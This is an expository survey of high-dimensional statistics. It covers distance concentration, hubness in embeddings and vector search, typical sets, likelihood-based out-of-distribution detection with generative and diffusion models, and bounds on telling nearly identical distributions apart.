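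An estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on the scale and on having enough points. An estimate in the thousands means little more than that the neighbours are all about equally far away. A low estimate can also mislead. Beyer and colleagues give the example of the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which are isolated points and so have dimension zero at a small enough scale, yet a sample of them is among the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search.

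Adding noise to low-dimensional data makes it high-dimensional. Kannan, Shin and Woodruff (2026), in *SVD Provably Denoises Nearest Neighbor Data*, consider points about 1 apart on an unknown k-dimensional subspace, with independent noise of standard deviation σ added to all d coordinates. The noise adds about 2dσ² to every squared distance, which doesn't affect which point is nearest because it is the same for all pairs. But the random variation around that amount, which is of order σ²√d, can change which point is nearest, and a Johnson-Lindenstrauss projection would preserve this variation along with the distances.

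They instead estimate the subspace from the data with the singular value decomposition, which finds the directions with the most variance, and project the points onto it. This reduces the variation to order σ²√k. If the original points spread widely enough in every direction of the subspace, the true nearest neighbours can then be recovered for σ up to order k^(−1/4). Above that level, no method can identify them in general.

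### Hubs

Distance concentration makes some points near neighbours of a great many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count, for each point x, the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k. They call points with very high counts "hubs" and measure hubness by the skewness of the counts, which is zero when the counts are distributed symmetrically.

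With 10,000 standard Gaussian points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

Hubs come from the width of the thin shell, which doesn't shrink as d grows. In high dimensions, a point whose norm is two standard deviations below average is, on average, about 1 closer to the other points than a typical point is. The distances from any one query to the other points have a standard deviation of only about 0.87, so for every query the inner point's expected distance is more than one standard deviation below average. It therefore appears in many nearest-neighbour lists. With cosine similarity, Gaussian data have no hubs, because dividing by the norm removes this advantage.

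Real data behave less extremely. Over 50 data sets, the rank correlation of skewness was 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled each coordinate's values among the points, which keeps the coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependence between coordinates. Hubness rose in most of the high-dimensional sets, so the dependence had been reducing it. In clustered data, the hubs were near the cluster centres.

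### Learned embeddings and vector search

Modern search systems turn each text or picture into an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes so that similar items lie close together. Embeddings typically have 384 to 3,072 dimensions. If embeddings were distributed like Gaussian points, search would hardly work.

Lopez Fune argues from the formulas above that concentration can make such systems retrieve the wrong documents, which a language model then relies on for its answer. The supporting experiments use 500 artificial points at a time, with independent coordinates, so they show how embeddings without any structure would behave. In Musco's slides, random images are all about equally far apart, while the distances between handwritten digits vary more.

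Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, measured real embeddings from ColBERT, a text-search model that gives each word or word fragment its own vector. In each of five document collections, even the query with the least contrast had a farthest vector 1.9 to 2.6 times as far away as its nearest. They count any ratio above 1 as meeting their theorem's condition, but this is too lenient because every finite data set without ties has such a ratio. A comparison with unstructured data is more informative, since a million Gaussian points in 768 dimensions would give a ratio of about 1.2. The counting rule gives a ratio of roughly 2 for a million points with an intrinsic dimension of 20.

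Direct estimates fall in the same range. Lakshman and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found intrinsic dimensions of 12 to 19 for image embeddings with 128 to 512 coordinates, and a 2024 study that found 20 to 60 for transformers (the networks behind language models) during training.

They doubt that low intrinsic dimension is a full explanation, because 32 dimensions already cause trouble. They ran two common approximate search methods on a million vectors and measured recall, the share of the true ten nearest neighbours that a method returns. One method follows links in a graph of neighbouring points, and the other searches only the most promising groups of vectors, here a quarter of them. Both methods lost recall on Gaussian data as the dimension grew, but recall held up on data from five separate clusters. The experiment shows that the contrast between near and far distances matters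 for these methods, but it does not show how much contrast real embeddings have, because both data sets were artificial.

Contrast also depends on how a system compares items. ColBERT finds the closest document vector for each query vector and adds up these distances. Lakshman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this sum keeps the contrast of the individual vectors, and they construct an example in which averaging over all pairs destroys it.

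Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, examined five language models with about 7 billion parameters each. When they compared the models' internal vectors by Euclidean distance, they generally found hubs that reflected no real similarity, even in some cases where the distances did not concentrate.

A language model chooses the next word by computing a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, not by Euclidean distance. If one treats the likeliest tokens as a text's nearest neighbours, some tokens are hubs, which are neighbours of very many texts. In every model, at least one token was among the ten likeliest continuations for more than 10,000 of 50,000 text fragments. These hubs are commas, line breaks and words like "the", which are common in ordinary text. On one collection of texts, the model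 Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it was not.

Hubs do more harm in document search. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries, each returning ten results. A version of the system that represented each passage by the vector of a single marker token never returned 97% of the passages. Even a system that spread its results perfectly evenly would leave out 30%, because there are only 69,800 places to fill. The excess arose largely because summarising passages this way pulled their vectors towards the centre of the space, where hubs form. A different summary, which kept the vectors' distances from the centre, spread the results much more evenly, with a quarter of the skewness of ordinary averaging.

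## Density, mass and typical points

The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is highest at the origin, but when d is large, a random draw almost never lands near it. The log density at a point x is ‖x‖²/2 lower than at the origin. For d = 3,072, it is therefore about 1,536 lower on the shell, near radius √d, and the density is lower by a factor of about 10^667. Yet the probability that a draw has norm below √d/2 is less than e^(−900).

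The reason is that volume shrinks faster than density grows towards the centre. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3,072, or about e^2,129, while the density at the edge of the smaller ball is only e^1,152 times the density on the shell. Multiplying the volume ratio by the density ratio gives e^(−977). The exponential method behind the Laurent-Massart bounds, with the best exponent, gives the same number as an upper bound on the probability that a point falls in the smaller ball.

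A biased coin has the same property. Suppose it lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with probability 3 × 10^(−13). Any particular sequence with 75 heads is about 850 billion times less probable, but there are 2.4 × 10^23 such sequences, so the probability of getting exactly 75 heads is 9%.

### The typical set

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, described where the mass lies by using the density itself. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −ln p(X) over random draws X. For d independent coordinates and a small tolerance ε, the typical set consists of all points x with

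|−ln p(x) − H| ≤ εd

When the coordinates share a distribution, −ln p(X) is a sum of d independent, identically distributed terms. Its random variation is of order √d, which is much smaller than εd when d is large, so the typical set contains nearly all the probability.

For a standard Gaussian, −ln p(x) is (d/2) ln(2π) + ‖x‖²/2, and its average H is (d/2) ln(2π) + d/2. Subtracting gives

−ln p(x) − H = (‖x‖² − d)/2

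The typical set is therefore the thin shell where ‖x‖² is within 2εd of d. With ε = 0.04 and d = 3,072, it consists of the points with norms between 53.2 and 57.6 and holds more than 99% of the mass. The origin is far outside it, because −ln p there is d/2 below its average.

If the variances λ₁, …, λ_d are unequal, the sum of x_i²/λ_i replaces ‖x‖². This sum has the same chi-square distribution whatever the variances are. A Gaussian with a low effective dimension therefore still has a thin typical set, a layer around an ellipsoid, even though its norm varies widely. For log-concave distributions in general, the variance of the log-density is at most d, twice the Gaussian value. It is zero for a uniform distribution on a cube, where the density is the same everywhere, so every point in the cube is typical, including the centre.

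### Unfamiliar pictures with high likelihood

A classifier returns a label for any input of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training data. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density to the training inputs and rejecting new inputs where that density is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that generate pictures and also compute a density, or likelihood, for any picture.

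Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns each picture x into a point z = f(x) with the same number of coordinates. Training pushes these points towards a standard Gaussian, whose density p_z then gives the density of the picture:

ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for the way f stretches or squeezes volume near x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by d, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

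After training on CIFAR-10, the generative model Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, this difference makes the density at a typical house number about 10^994 times higher than at a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Glow trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

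Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by variance. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the mean picture, which is roughly the same for both data sets. The expected difference in log-density is then

½ tr(A(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR))

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at the mean. For a simplified Glow, in which the volume term is the same for every picture, A contributes a negative factor for each colour channel. SVHN has less variance than CIFAR-10 in all three channels (49.6 against 61.9 in red, 52.7 against 59.2 in green and 53.6 against 68.1 in blue, summed over the pixels). A negative factor times a negative difference is positive, so SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The explanation also predicts that fading a picture towards grey raises its likelihood, and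 it did.

A standard Gaussian shows the same effect. SVHN images have 82% of the usual variance. If images with that variance were points in the Gaussian's space, their norms would be near 50 instead of 55. Their log-density would be about 270 higher, but they would lie closer to the origin than the shell does, in a region where samples almost never fall.

Variance explains the direction of the effect, but a Gaussian cannot reproduce its size. Under a Gaussian with CIFAR-10's mean and covariance, the log-density of CIFAR-10 images averages d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, below its peak. No other images could exceed that average by more than this amount, but under Glow, SVHN's average was 1.075 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's. Glow's learned density must therefore have a much sharper peak than a Gaussian.

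### The typicality test

The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but it never generated anything that looked like a house number. Likewise, a high-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin has its highest density there but negligible mass nearby. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

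The test takes a batch of M inputs and compares their average −ln p with the training-set average, which serves as an estimate of the entropy. To set the threshold, one repeatedly draws batches of M familiar pictures that the model did not train on and finds the distance from the training average within which 99% of these batches fall. A new batch that lies farther away counts as unfamiliar. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow.

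| Training pictures | New pictures | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |

One comparison method used the thin shell directly, checking whether f(x) lies near the sphere of radius √d. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected only 9%, 19% and 35% of the SVHN batches, but it did better than the typicality test on ImageNet images.

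The typicality test fails when familiar and unfamiliar data have similar likelihoods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, even with M = 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the average likelihood of the CIFAR pictures was closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no threshold could separate them.

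A detector that guards a classifier has to judge one input at a time, but *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that the typicality test gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to a single input. If photographs behaved like a Gaussian, one picture would be enough. The log-density of a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 39, while SVHN's log-likelihood is about 2,300 higher than CIFAR-10's in the same units. Since the test missed more than half of the SVHN pairs, the log-likelihood must vary by something like 1,000 from one CIFAR-10 picture to the next, so under this model's density photographs fill a broad band instead of a thin shell. Smooth pictures have higher likelihoods than busy ones.

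### Errors in the fitted model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that typicality is the wrong explanation for why models give high density to out-of-distribution images. They assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, however many samples were drawn. If so, the true density at house numbers is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. They concede that nobody can test this assumption.

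A small error can make a model assign higher probability to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. In the paper's example, the true distribution is uniform over a million pictures, and the unfamiliar set contains 10,000 others. The model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar pictures to the unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar picture then has probability 10^(−6), slightly more than each familiar one. The average log-likelihood of familiar pictures drops only from −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of what the model generates is still correct. With 100 unfamiliar pictures instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% is enough. Something similar could happen with real pictures, because there are far more ways to make a textured image than a smooth one.

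This account is compatible with much of the typicality argument. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the fitted model, and that model does have regions of high density that it almost never samples. The objection is to the further inference that the real distribution of photographs has such regions at house numbers. Zhang and colleagues also accept that the typicality test can be useful. If errors in the model give some unfamiliar inputs abnormally high likelihoods, a test that flags such likelihoods will catch them.

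They also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. In the coin example, one can replace a single sequence with 75 heads in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads. The new set has the same size and slightly more probability, but now the all-heads sequence counts as normal and the removed one as an anomaly. This is a fair criticism of any claim that small size and high probability uniquely determine the typical set. Flagging 100 heads requires some other reason, such as a suspicion that someone has rigged the coin.

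The most general result is that no score computed from a single input works against every alternative. Suppose each point drawn from a standard Gaussian in the plane is moved to the diagonal without changing its distance from the origin. The points now lie on a line, but their densities under the Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so neither a likelihood threshold nor the typicality test can detect the change better than guessing. Similarly, in d = 3,072 dimensions, a point with one coordinate equal to √d and zeros elsewhere has a typical norm but looks nothing like a Gaussian draw. Designing a useful detector therefore requires some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter.

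They also argue against the typicality explanation because perfect detection is impossible if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap at all. This argument is weaker, since the unavoidable error can be negligible. For example, a standard Gaussian overlaps everywhere with one that has 82% of its variance, but in high dimensions a threshold on the norm separates them with very few mistakes.

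### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set aside errors in the model and suppose that the density is known exactly. Their objection is that density changes with the way one writes down the data. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of f(X) at f(x) is

p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so stretching the space around a point lowers the density there and squeezing raises it. The same photograph can be a list of brightness values, their logarithms or a compressed file, and none of these choices makes its subject more or less unusual.

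For example, applying the normal distribution function Φ to every coordinate of Gaussian points makes them uniform on a cube, as in the earlier argument for the solid cube. The origin was the densest point, but it moves to the centre of the cube, where the density is 1, the same as everywhere else. Every point is now typical, although the change lost no information. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar map exists for any distribution with positive density on a convex region. In two or more dimensions, a map can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

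They also built an example with a known density, an image of 15,625 pixels, almost all nearly black and roughly one in a thousand white. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but these occupy such a small range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones. Both the likelihood rule and the typicality rule flag a particular dark grey instead.

The probability of a region does not depend on the coordinates, so the objection does not affect the facts about where Gaussian mass lies. A density test in pixel coordinates may still succeed on a given problem, but only if those coordinates happen to suit the anomalies of interest. One remedy is to divide p(x) by the density of a chosen background distribution, since a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The background distribution is then an explicit guess about what anomalies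 look like.

The two objections differ on whether house numbers lie outside the true distribution of CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the pictures makes the density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues answer the argument from coordinates by noting that a point of zero density keeps zero density under any invertible map. Researchers have not settled the matter. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports the explanations from typicality and model error, and the view that likelihoods mostly reflect low-level features, which differ little between data sets.

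### Detectors built on diffusion models

Recent detectors mostly use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model learns the score, the gradient of the log-density, of pictures with various amounts of added noise. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, turn this into a typicality measure:

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

where s(x) is the score and κ(x) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density along each coordinate. For a smooth density, the numerator and denominator have the same average. For a Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, T(x) is ‖x‖²/(dσ²), which is close to 1 exactly when x lies on the thin shell.

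On real data, T(x) is not reliably centred on 1, so Barkley and colleagues estimate its distribution on familiar inputs and flag values that are rare there, whether high or low. They do this at two noise levels and keep the more suspicious result. The table compares their method with others on nine pairs of data sets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. It gives AUROC values, the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar picture as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

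| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Mean of nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio (Glow) | 0.064 | 0.520 | 0.524 |
| Likelihood (diffusion model) | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.652 |
| Typicality test (Glow) | 0.870 | 0.548 | 0.832 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.892 |
| DiffPath (shape of the denoising path) | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.918 |
| Density of states (several statistics) | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.928 |
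| MSMA (scores at several noise levels) | 0.957 | 0.615 | 0.928 |

Diffusion models still show the original failure, with likelihoods that rank a house number as more normal than a CIFAR-10 picture about 91% of the time. Scores based on typicality do far better than raw likelihood, but the best methods combine several measurements. The likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates, came last of the seven methods, so this invariance does not help much if the background distribution is a poor guess. No method did much better than chance on CIFAR-100. SCOPED's main advantage is speed, since it needs the equivalent of four passes through the network, against ten for DiffPath and MSMA and 1,000 for the diffusion likelihood.

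*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues to show that a single score also cannot always tell two kinds of unfamiliar input apart. Its detector, DISC, compares noisy pictures with their denoised versions at many noise levels, using measures such as pixel error, perceptual similarity and texture. With ImageNet as the familiar set, DISC's average AUROC was 0.74, against 0.65 for the best of ten scores computed from a classifier. With CIFAR-10, DISC scored 0.83, against 0.84 for the best of the ten.

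The larger gain was in identifying which of five kinds an unfamiliar input belonged to. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, a small network using DISC's measurements was right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for one using the best single score. But a network using all ten older scores together also reached 71%, so most of the improvement on that data set came from using more than one number. On ImageNet, DISC kept a clear lead, with 62% against 34%.

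Typicality is better defined when the distribution is exactly Gaussian and the coordinates are fixed, as with the noise a diffusion model starts from. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for starting noise that makes a video model show a robot's action going wrong, such as a bag spilling its contents. The noise can have a dimension d of about a million, and an unconstrained search drifts to untypical points that produce implausible videos. The method therefore penalises the squared difference between the noise's norm and √d. Because a point can have the right norm and still contain a visible pattern, it also penalises correlations between coordinates and uneven power across spatial frequencies. The complete method raised the share of possible failures that the video model revealed from 54% to 94%.

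## How small differences between distributions become decisive

Two distributions can differ so little in each coordinate that a single coordinate gives almost no information about which one a point came from. Thousands of coordinates together can still identify the source almost with certainty. The effect is easiest to calculate for an ideal classifier, which is given both distributions exactly and so doesn't have to learn the difference from examples.

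### The best possible accuracy

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no point could come from both. If they have densities p and q, the difference is largest on the set where p is greater than q.

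Suppose a point comes from P or from Q with probability 1/2 each, and a classifier answers "P" for points in a set A and "Q" for all others. It is right with probability

½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

The best choice of A is the set where p > q, so the highest possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. If the total variation distance is 0.2, the highest possible accuracy is 60%, however large the classifier. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2020), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note that processing the points first cannot increase the distance, and that an invertible change of coordinates leaves it the same. Density, unlike this distance, depends on the coordinates.

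### A slightly larger variance

Two normal distributions have mean 0, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 1 + η. In one dimension with η = 0.05, the wider one has the higher density beyond ±1.01. The narrower distribution puts 68.9% of its probability between those points and the wider one 67.7%. The total variation distance is therefore about 0.012, and the best possible accuracy in telling which distribution a single draw came from is 50.6% if both are equally likely.

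Now give each point d independent coordinates of this kind. The ratio of the two densities depends on the point only through its norm, so the ideal classifier compares the squared norm with a threshold:

‖x‖² > d · (1 + η) ln(1 + η) / η

The points lie near two thin shells of radius √d and √(d(1 + η)). For small η, the radii differ by about η√d/2, while the distances of points from the centre have a standard deviation of about 0.71 within each shell, whatever the dimension. The shells therefore overlap heavily when η is below 1/√d and separate when η is well above 1/√d.

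The error rate has a simple approximation. The logarithm of the norm has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d) in both classes, and its two typical values are ½ ln(1 + η) apart. A threshold halfway between them gives an error rate of about

Φ(−√(d/8) · ln(1 + η))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table gives the ideal classifier's error rates.

| Dimension d | Variance 1% larger | Variance 5% larger | Variance 10% larger |
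|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 49% | 43% | 37% |
| 3,072 | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| 150,528 | 9% | 1 in 10¹¹ | below 1 in 10³⁸ |

With η = 0.05, the radii are 55.4 and 56.8 at d = 3,072, a difference of about two standard deviations, so one point in six falls on the wrong side of the threshold. At d = 150,528 the radii are 388.0 and 397.6, more than 13 standard deviations apart. For a 1% error rate, the variances must differ by about 13% in the lower dimension but only 1.7% in the higher one.

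Devroye and colleagues proved bounds that cover any two Gaussians with the same mean. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂ − I, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices and I is the identity. These are the relative changes in variance along d suitable directions. With ρ = √(λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

min(1, ρ)/100 ≤ TV ≤ (3/2) · min(1, ρ)

In the example every λ is η, so ρ = η√d, which confirms that 1/√d is the critical size for η. When η√d is small and d is large, the distance is about 0.28·η√d, well inside the bounds. The lower bound never exceeds 0.01, so it can't guarantee an accuracy above 50.5%. The constants are loose because Devroye and colleagues did not try to optimise them.

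### A slightly shifted mean

Suppose instead that both classes have variance 1 and that the second has mean δ in every coordinate. For any two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix Σ and with means μ₁ and μ₂, the total variation distance has an exact formula, which Devroye and colleagues quote from earlier work. The best error rate is Φ(−m/2), where

m² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

With independent coordinates of variance 1, m is the distance between the means, δ√d, so the error rate is

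Φ(−δ√d/2)

If two equally likely classes have independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and each coordinate has mean 0 in one class and δ in the other, the ideal classifier adds up the d coordinates and compares the sum with δd/2. The sum has mean 0 in one class and δd in the other, and its standard deviation is √d in both, so the means are δ√d standard deviations apart. For δ = 0.05, the classifier's error rate is 49% in one dimension, 8.3% at d = 3,072 and about 1 in 10²² at d = 150,528.

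The norm is of little use here, even though the two classes can be told apart almost perfectly. At d = 3,072 the shift raises the typical norm by only 0.07, a tenth of the shell's standard deviation, so a threshold on the norm is wrong 48% of the time. Even at d = 150,528 it is wrong 37% of the time.

In the lecture slides *High-dimensional Gaussians*, Hsu considers how far apart the centres of two standard Gaussians must be for the two to be told apart. A classifier that knows the direction from one centre to the other can project the points onto it and ignore everything else. The centres then need to be only 4.65 apart for an error rate of 1%, in any dimension. The two shells of radius √d still overlap at that distance if d is large, since they are disjoint only when their centres are much more than √d apart, and √d is 55 for d = 3,072. Hsu points out that requiring disjoint shells ignores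 the fact that random directions are nearly perpendicular.

When two Gaussians differ in both mean and covariance, the total variation distance between them has no known closed formula. *Polynomial Time and Private Learning of Unbounded Gaussian Mixture Models* (2023) gives a bound for nearly identical Gaussians. When the distance is below 1/600, it lies between Δ/200 and Δ/√2, where Δ is the larger of the covariance term ρ and the mean term m, which is measured with the first covariance matrix. Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, gave an algorithm that computes the distance to any desired relative accuracy, rather than only within a constant factor.

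### Adding up weak evidence

The thin shells in the variance example are one instance of a more general mechanism. When the coordinates are independent, the density of a point is the product of the densities of its coordinates, so the logarithm of p/q is a sum with one term per coordinate. Each term is a small piece of evidence for one class or the other. In the mean example, a coordinate x contributes δx − δ²/2 in favour of the shifted class. For a point from that class, the contribution has mean δ²/2 and standard deviation δ, which is 40 times larger than the mean when δ = 0.05. Over d coordinates, the mean of the sum grows to dδ²/2 but its standard deviation grows only to δ√d, so the mean eventually exceeds the standard deviation.

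To prove this for any pair of distributions, one needs a measure of overlap that behaves well under products. The Hellinger affinity is

Aff(P, Q) = ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that cannot produce the same point. If P and Q are products of d independent coordinates, the integrand factors, so

Aff(P, Q) = Aff(P₁, Q₁) × … × Aff(P_d, Q_d)

*Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* (2025) traces the use of this rule to a 1948 paper by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani.

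The affinity bounds the best error rate from both sides. At each point the ideal classifier picks the class with the higher density, so its error rate is half the integral of min(p, q), which equals (1 − TV)/2. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so

best error rate ≤ Aff/2

For the other direction, √(pq) is the same as √(min(p, q) · max(p, q)). The two functions under the root integrate to 1 − TV and 1 + TV, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality Aff² ≤ 1 − TV², and therefore

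TV ≤ √(1 − Aff²)

Suppose the d coordinates are independent and the two distributions have affinity 1 − h in each. Their joint affinity is (1 − h)^d, which is at most e^(−hd), and the best error rate is at most ½e^(−hd). However small h is, the error rate falls exponentially once d exceeds 1/h. If d is far below 1/h, the joint affinity is close to 1 and no classifier does much better than guessing.

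Shifting the mean of a normal coordinate with variance 1 by δ gives an affinity of e^(−δ²/8) between the original and shifted distributions. Changing the variance to 1 + η instead gives an h, which is one minus the affinity, of about η²/16 for small η. The value of 1/h is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to tell the two distributions apart. For changes of 0.05, it is about 3,200 for the mean and 6,700 for the variance. With the mean shifted by 0.05 in each of 3,072 independent coordinates, the affinity bounds put the best classifier's error rate between 4% and 19% when both distributions are equally likely, and the exact value is 8.3%.

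Total variation distance has no such product rule. If a fair coin and a slightly biased one land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5001, the distance is 0.0001 per toss and only about 0.004 after 3,072 tosses. If one machine never prints an error code and another prints one with probability 0.0001 per use, the distance is again 0.0001 per use, but after 3,072 uses it is 0.26, because a single error code identifies the second machine. The affinity distinguishes the two cases, since h is about 5 × 10^(−9) for the coins and 5 × 10^(−5) for the machines.

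Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved general bounds on the distance between product distributions. If the coordinates have total variation distances t₁, …, t_d, the distance between the products is at most t₁ + … + t_d and at least a constant times √(t₁² + … + t_d²). For equal distances these bounds differ by a factor of order √d, and no pair of bounds that uses only the t's is better. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) adds that the affinity determines, up to constants, how many identically distributed coordinates a classifier needs to reach a fixed accuracy, but it does not determine how many are needed for an accuracy barely above chance.

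The same accumulation occurs in text. A detector recognises a statistical watermark by combining slight evidence from many words. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) lists the Hellinger bounds for a sequence of independent draws.

The argument has three premises: the difference affects many coordinates, the coordinates are close to independent, and the classifier can add up the evidence. Any of them can fail on real data.

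### Coordinates that vary together

Suppose that every pair of coordinates has correlation c, as if a random amount of brightness were added to all the pixels of a picture at once. The average of d such coordinates has variance c + (1 − c)/d, which never falls below c. If one class has its mean shifted by δ in every coordinate, the best error rate is therefore never below

Φ(−δ/(2√c))

With δ = 0.05 and c = 0.1, this is 47% regardless of the number of coordinates. Both the 3,072 coordinates of a small image and the 150,528 of a larger one then provide about as much information as ten independent coordinates.

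Correlation between coordinates can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the direction of the shift. If half the coordinates shift up by δ and the other half down by δ, the classifier can subtract the sum of one half from the sum of the other, which cancels the shared brightness. At d = 3,072 the error rate is then 7.2%, slightly lower than the 8.3% for independent coordinates. In general, a shift is harder to detect the more closely it follows the directions in which each class varies most.

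The variance example fails in a similar way when each point has its own random scale, as photographs do because their contrast varies. If that scale varies by about 10%, a class with 5% more variance has norms only about 2.5% larger, and the best error rate stays near 45% however many dimensions there are.

Unequal variances across directions alone reduce accuracy less. If one class is Gaussian with any covariance matrix Σ and the other is Gaussian with covariance (1 + η)Σ, every λ equals η, as before. An ideal classifier that first rescales each direction to variance 1 therefore still has a 17% error rate for η = 0.05 at d = 3,072. A classifier that thresholds the raw norm does much worse. If the variance in the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i, the effective dimension is about 45 and this classifier's error rate is about 45%.

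### Differences in only a few coordinates

If the classes differ by δ in k known coordinates and not at all in the others, the error rate is Φ(−δ√k/2), which does not depend on the total number of coordinates d. With a shift of 0.05 in ten coordinates, the error rate is 47%, whether the point has a hundred coordinates or a million. Raising the resolution of a picture helps only if the new pixels also differ between the classes.

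The task is harder if the affected coordinates change from point to point. *Detection of sparse additive functions* (2010) summarises the conditions for separating the classes when K of d normal coordinates are shifted by a. If K is at least about √d, the classes separate when Ka is much larger than √d, the standard deviation of the sum of all the coordinates, and no method can separate them when Ka is much smaller. For example, if 10,000 of 150,528 coordinates are shifted by 0.05, a classifier given the positions of the shifted coordinates has an error rate of 0.6%, while one that has to add up all the coordinates has an error rate of 26%.

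With fewer than √d shifted coordinates, a small shift no longer leaves a noticeable trace in the sum. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this range. In their model each coordinate has probability d^(−β) of a shift of √(2r ln d), with β between 1/2 and 1. As d grows, the error rate of the ideal test tends to zero if r is above a detection boundary and to that of random guessing if r is below it. The boundary is

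r = β − 1/2 for β up to 3/4, and r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for larger β

For d = 150,528, these formulas give the following shifts, in standard deviations. The values are approximate because the theorem describes the limit of large d.

| Average number of shifted coordinates | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|
| 118 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 |

With a shift of 2.4, a classifier that used only the 20 affected coordinates would have an error rate of less than one in ten million. When it is not known which coordinates are affected, the same shift is at the limit of what any method can detect, because many of the other 150,508 coordinates have values just as large by chance.

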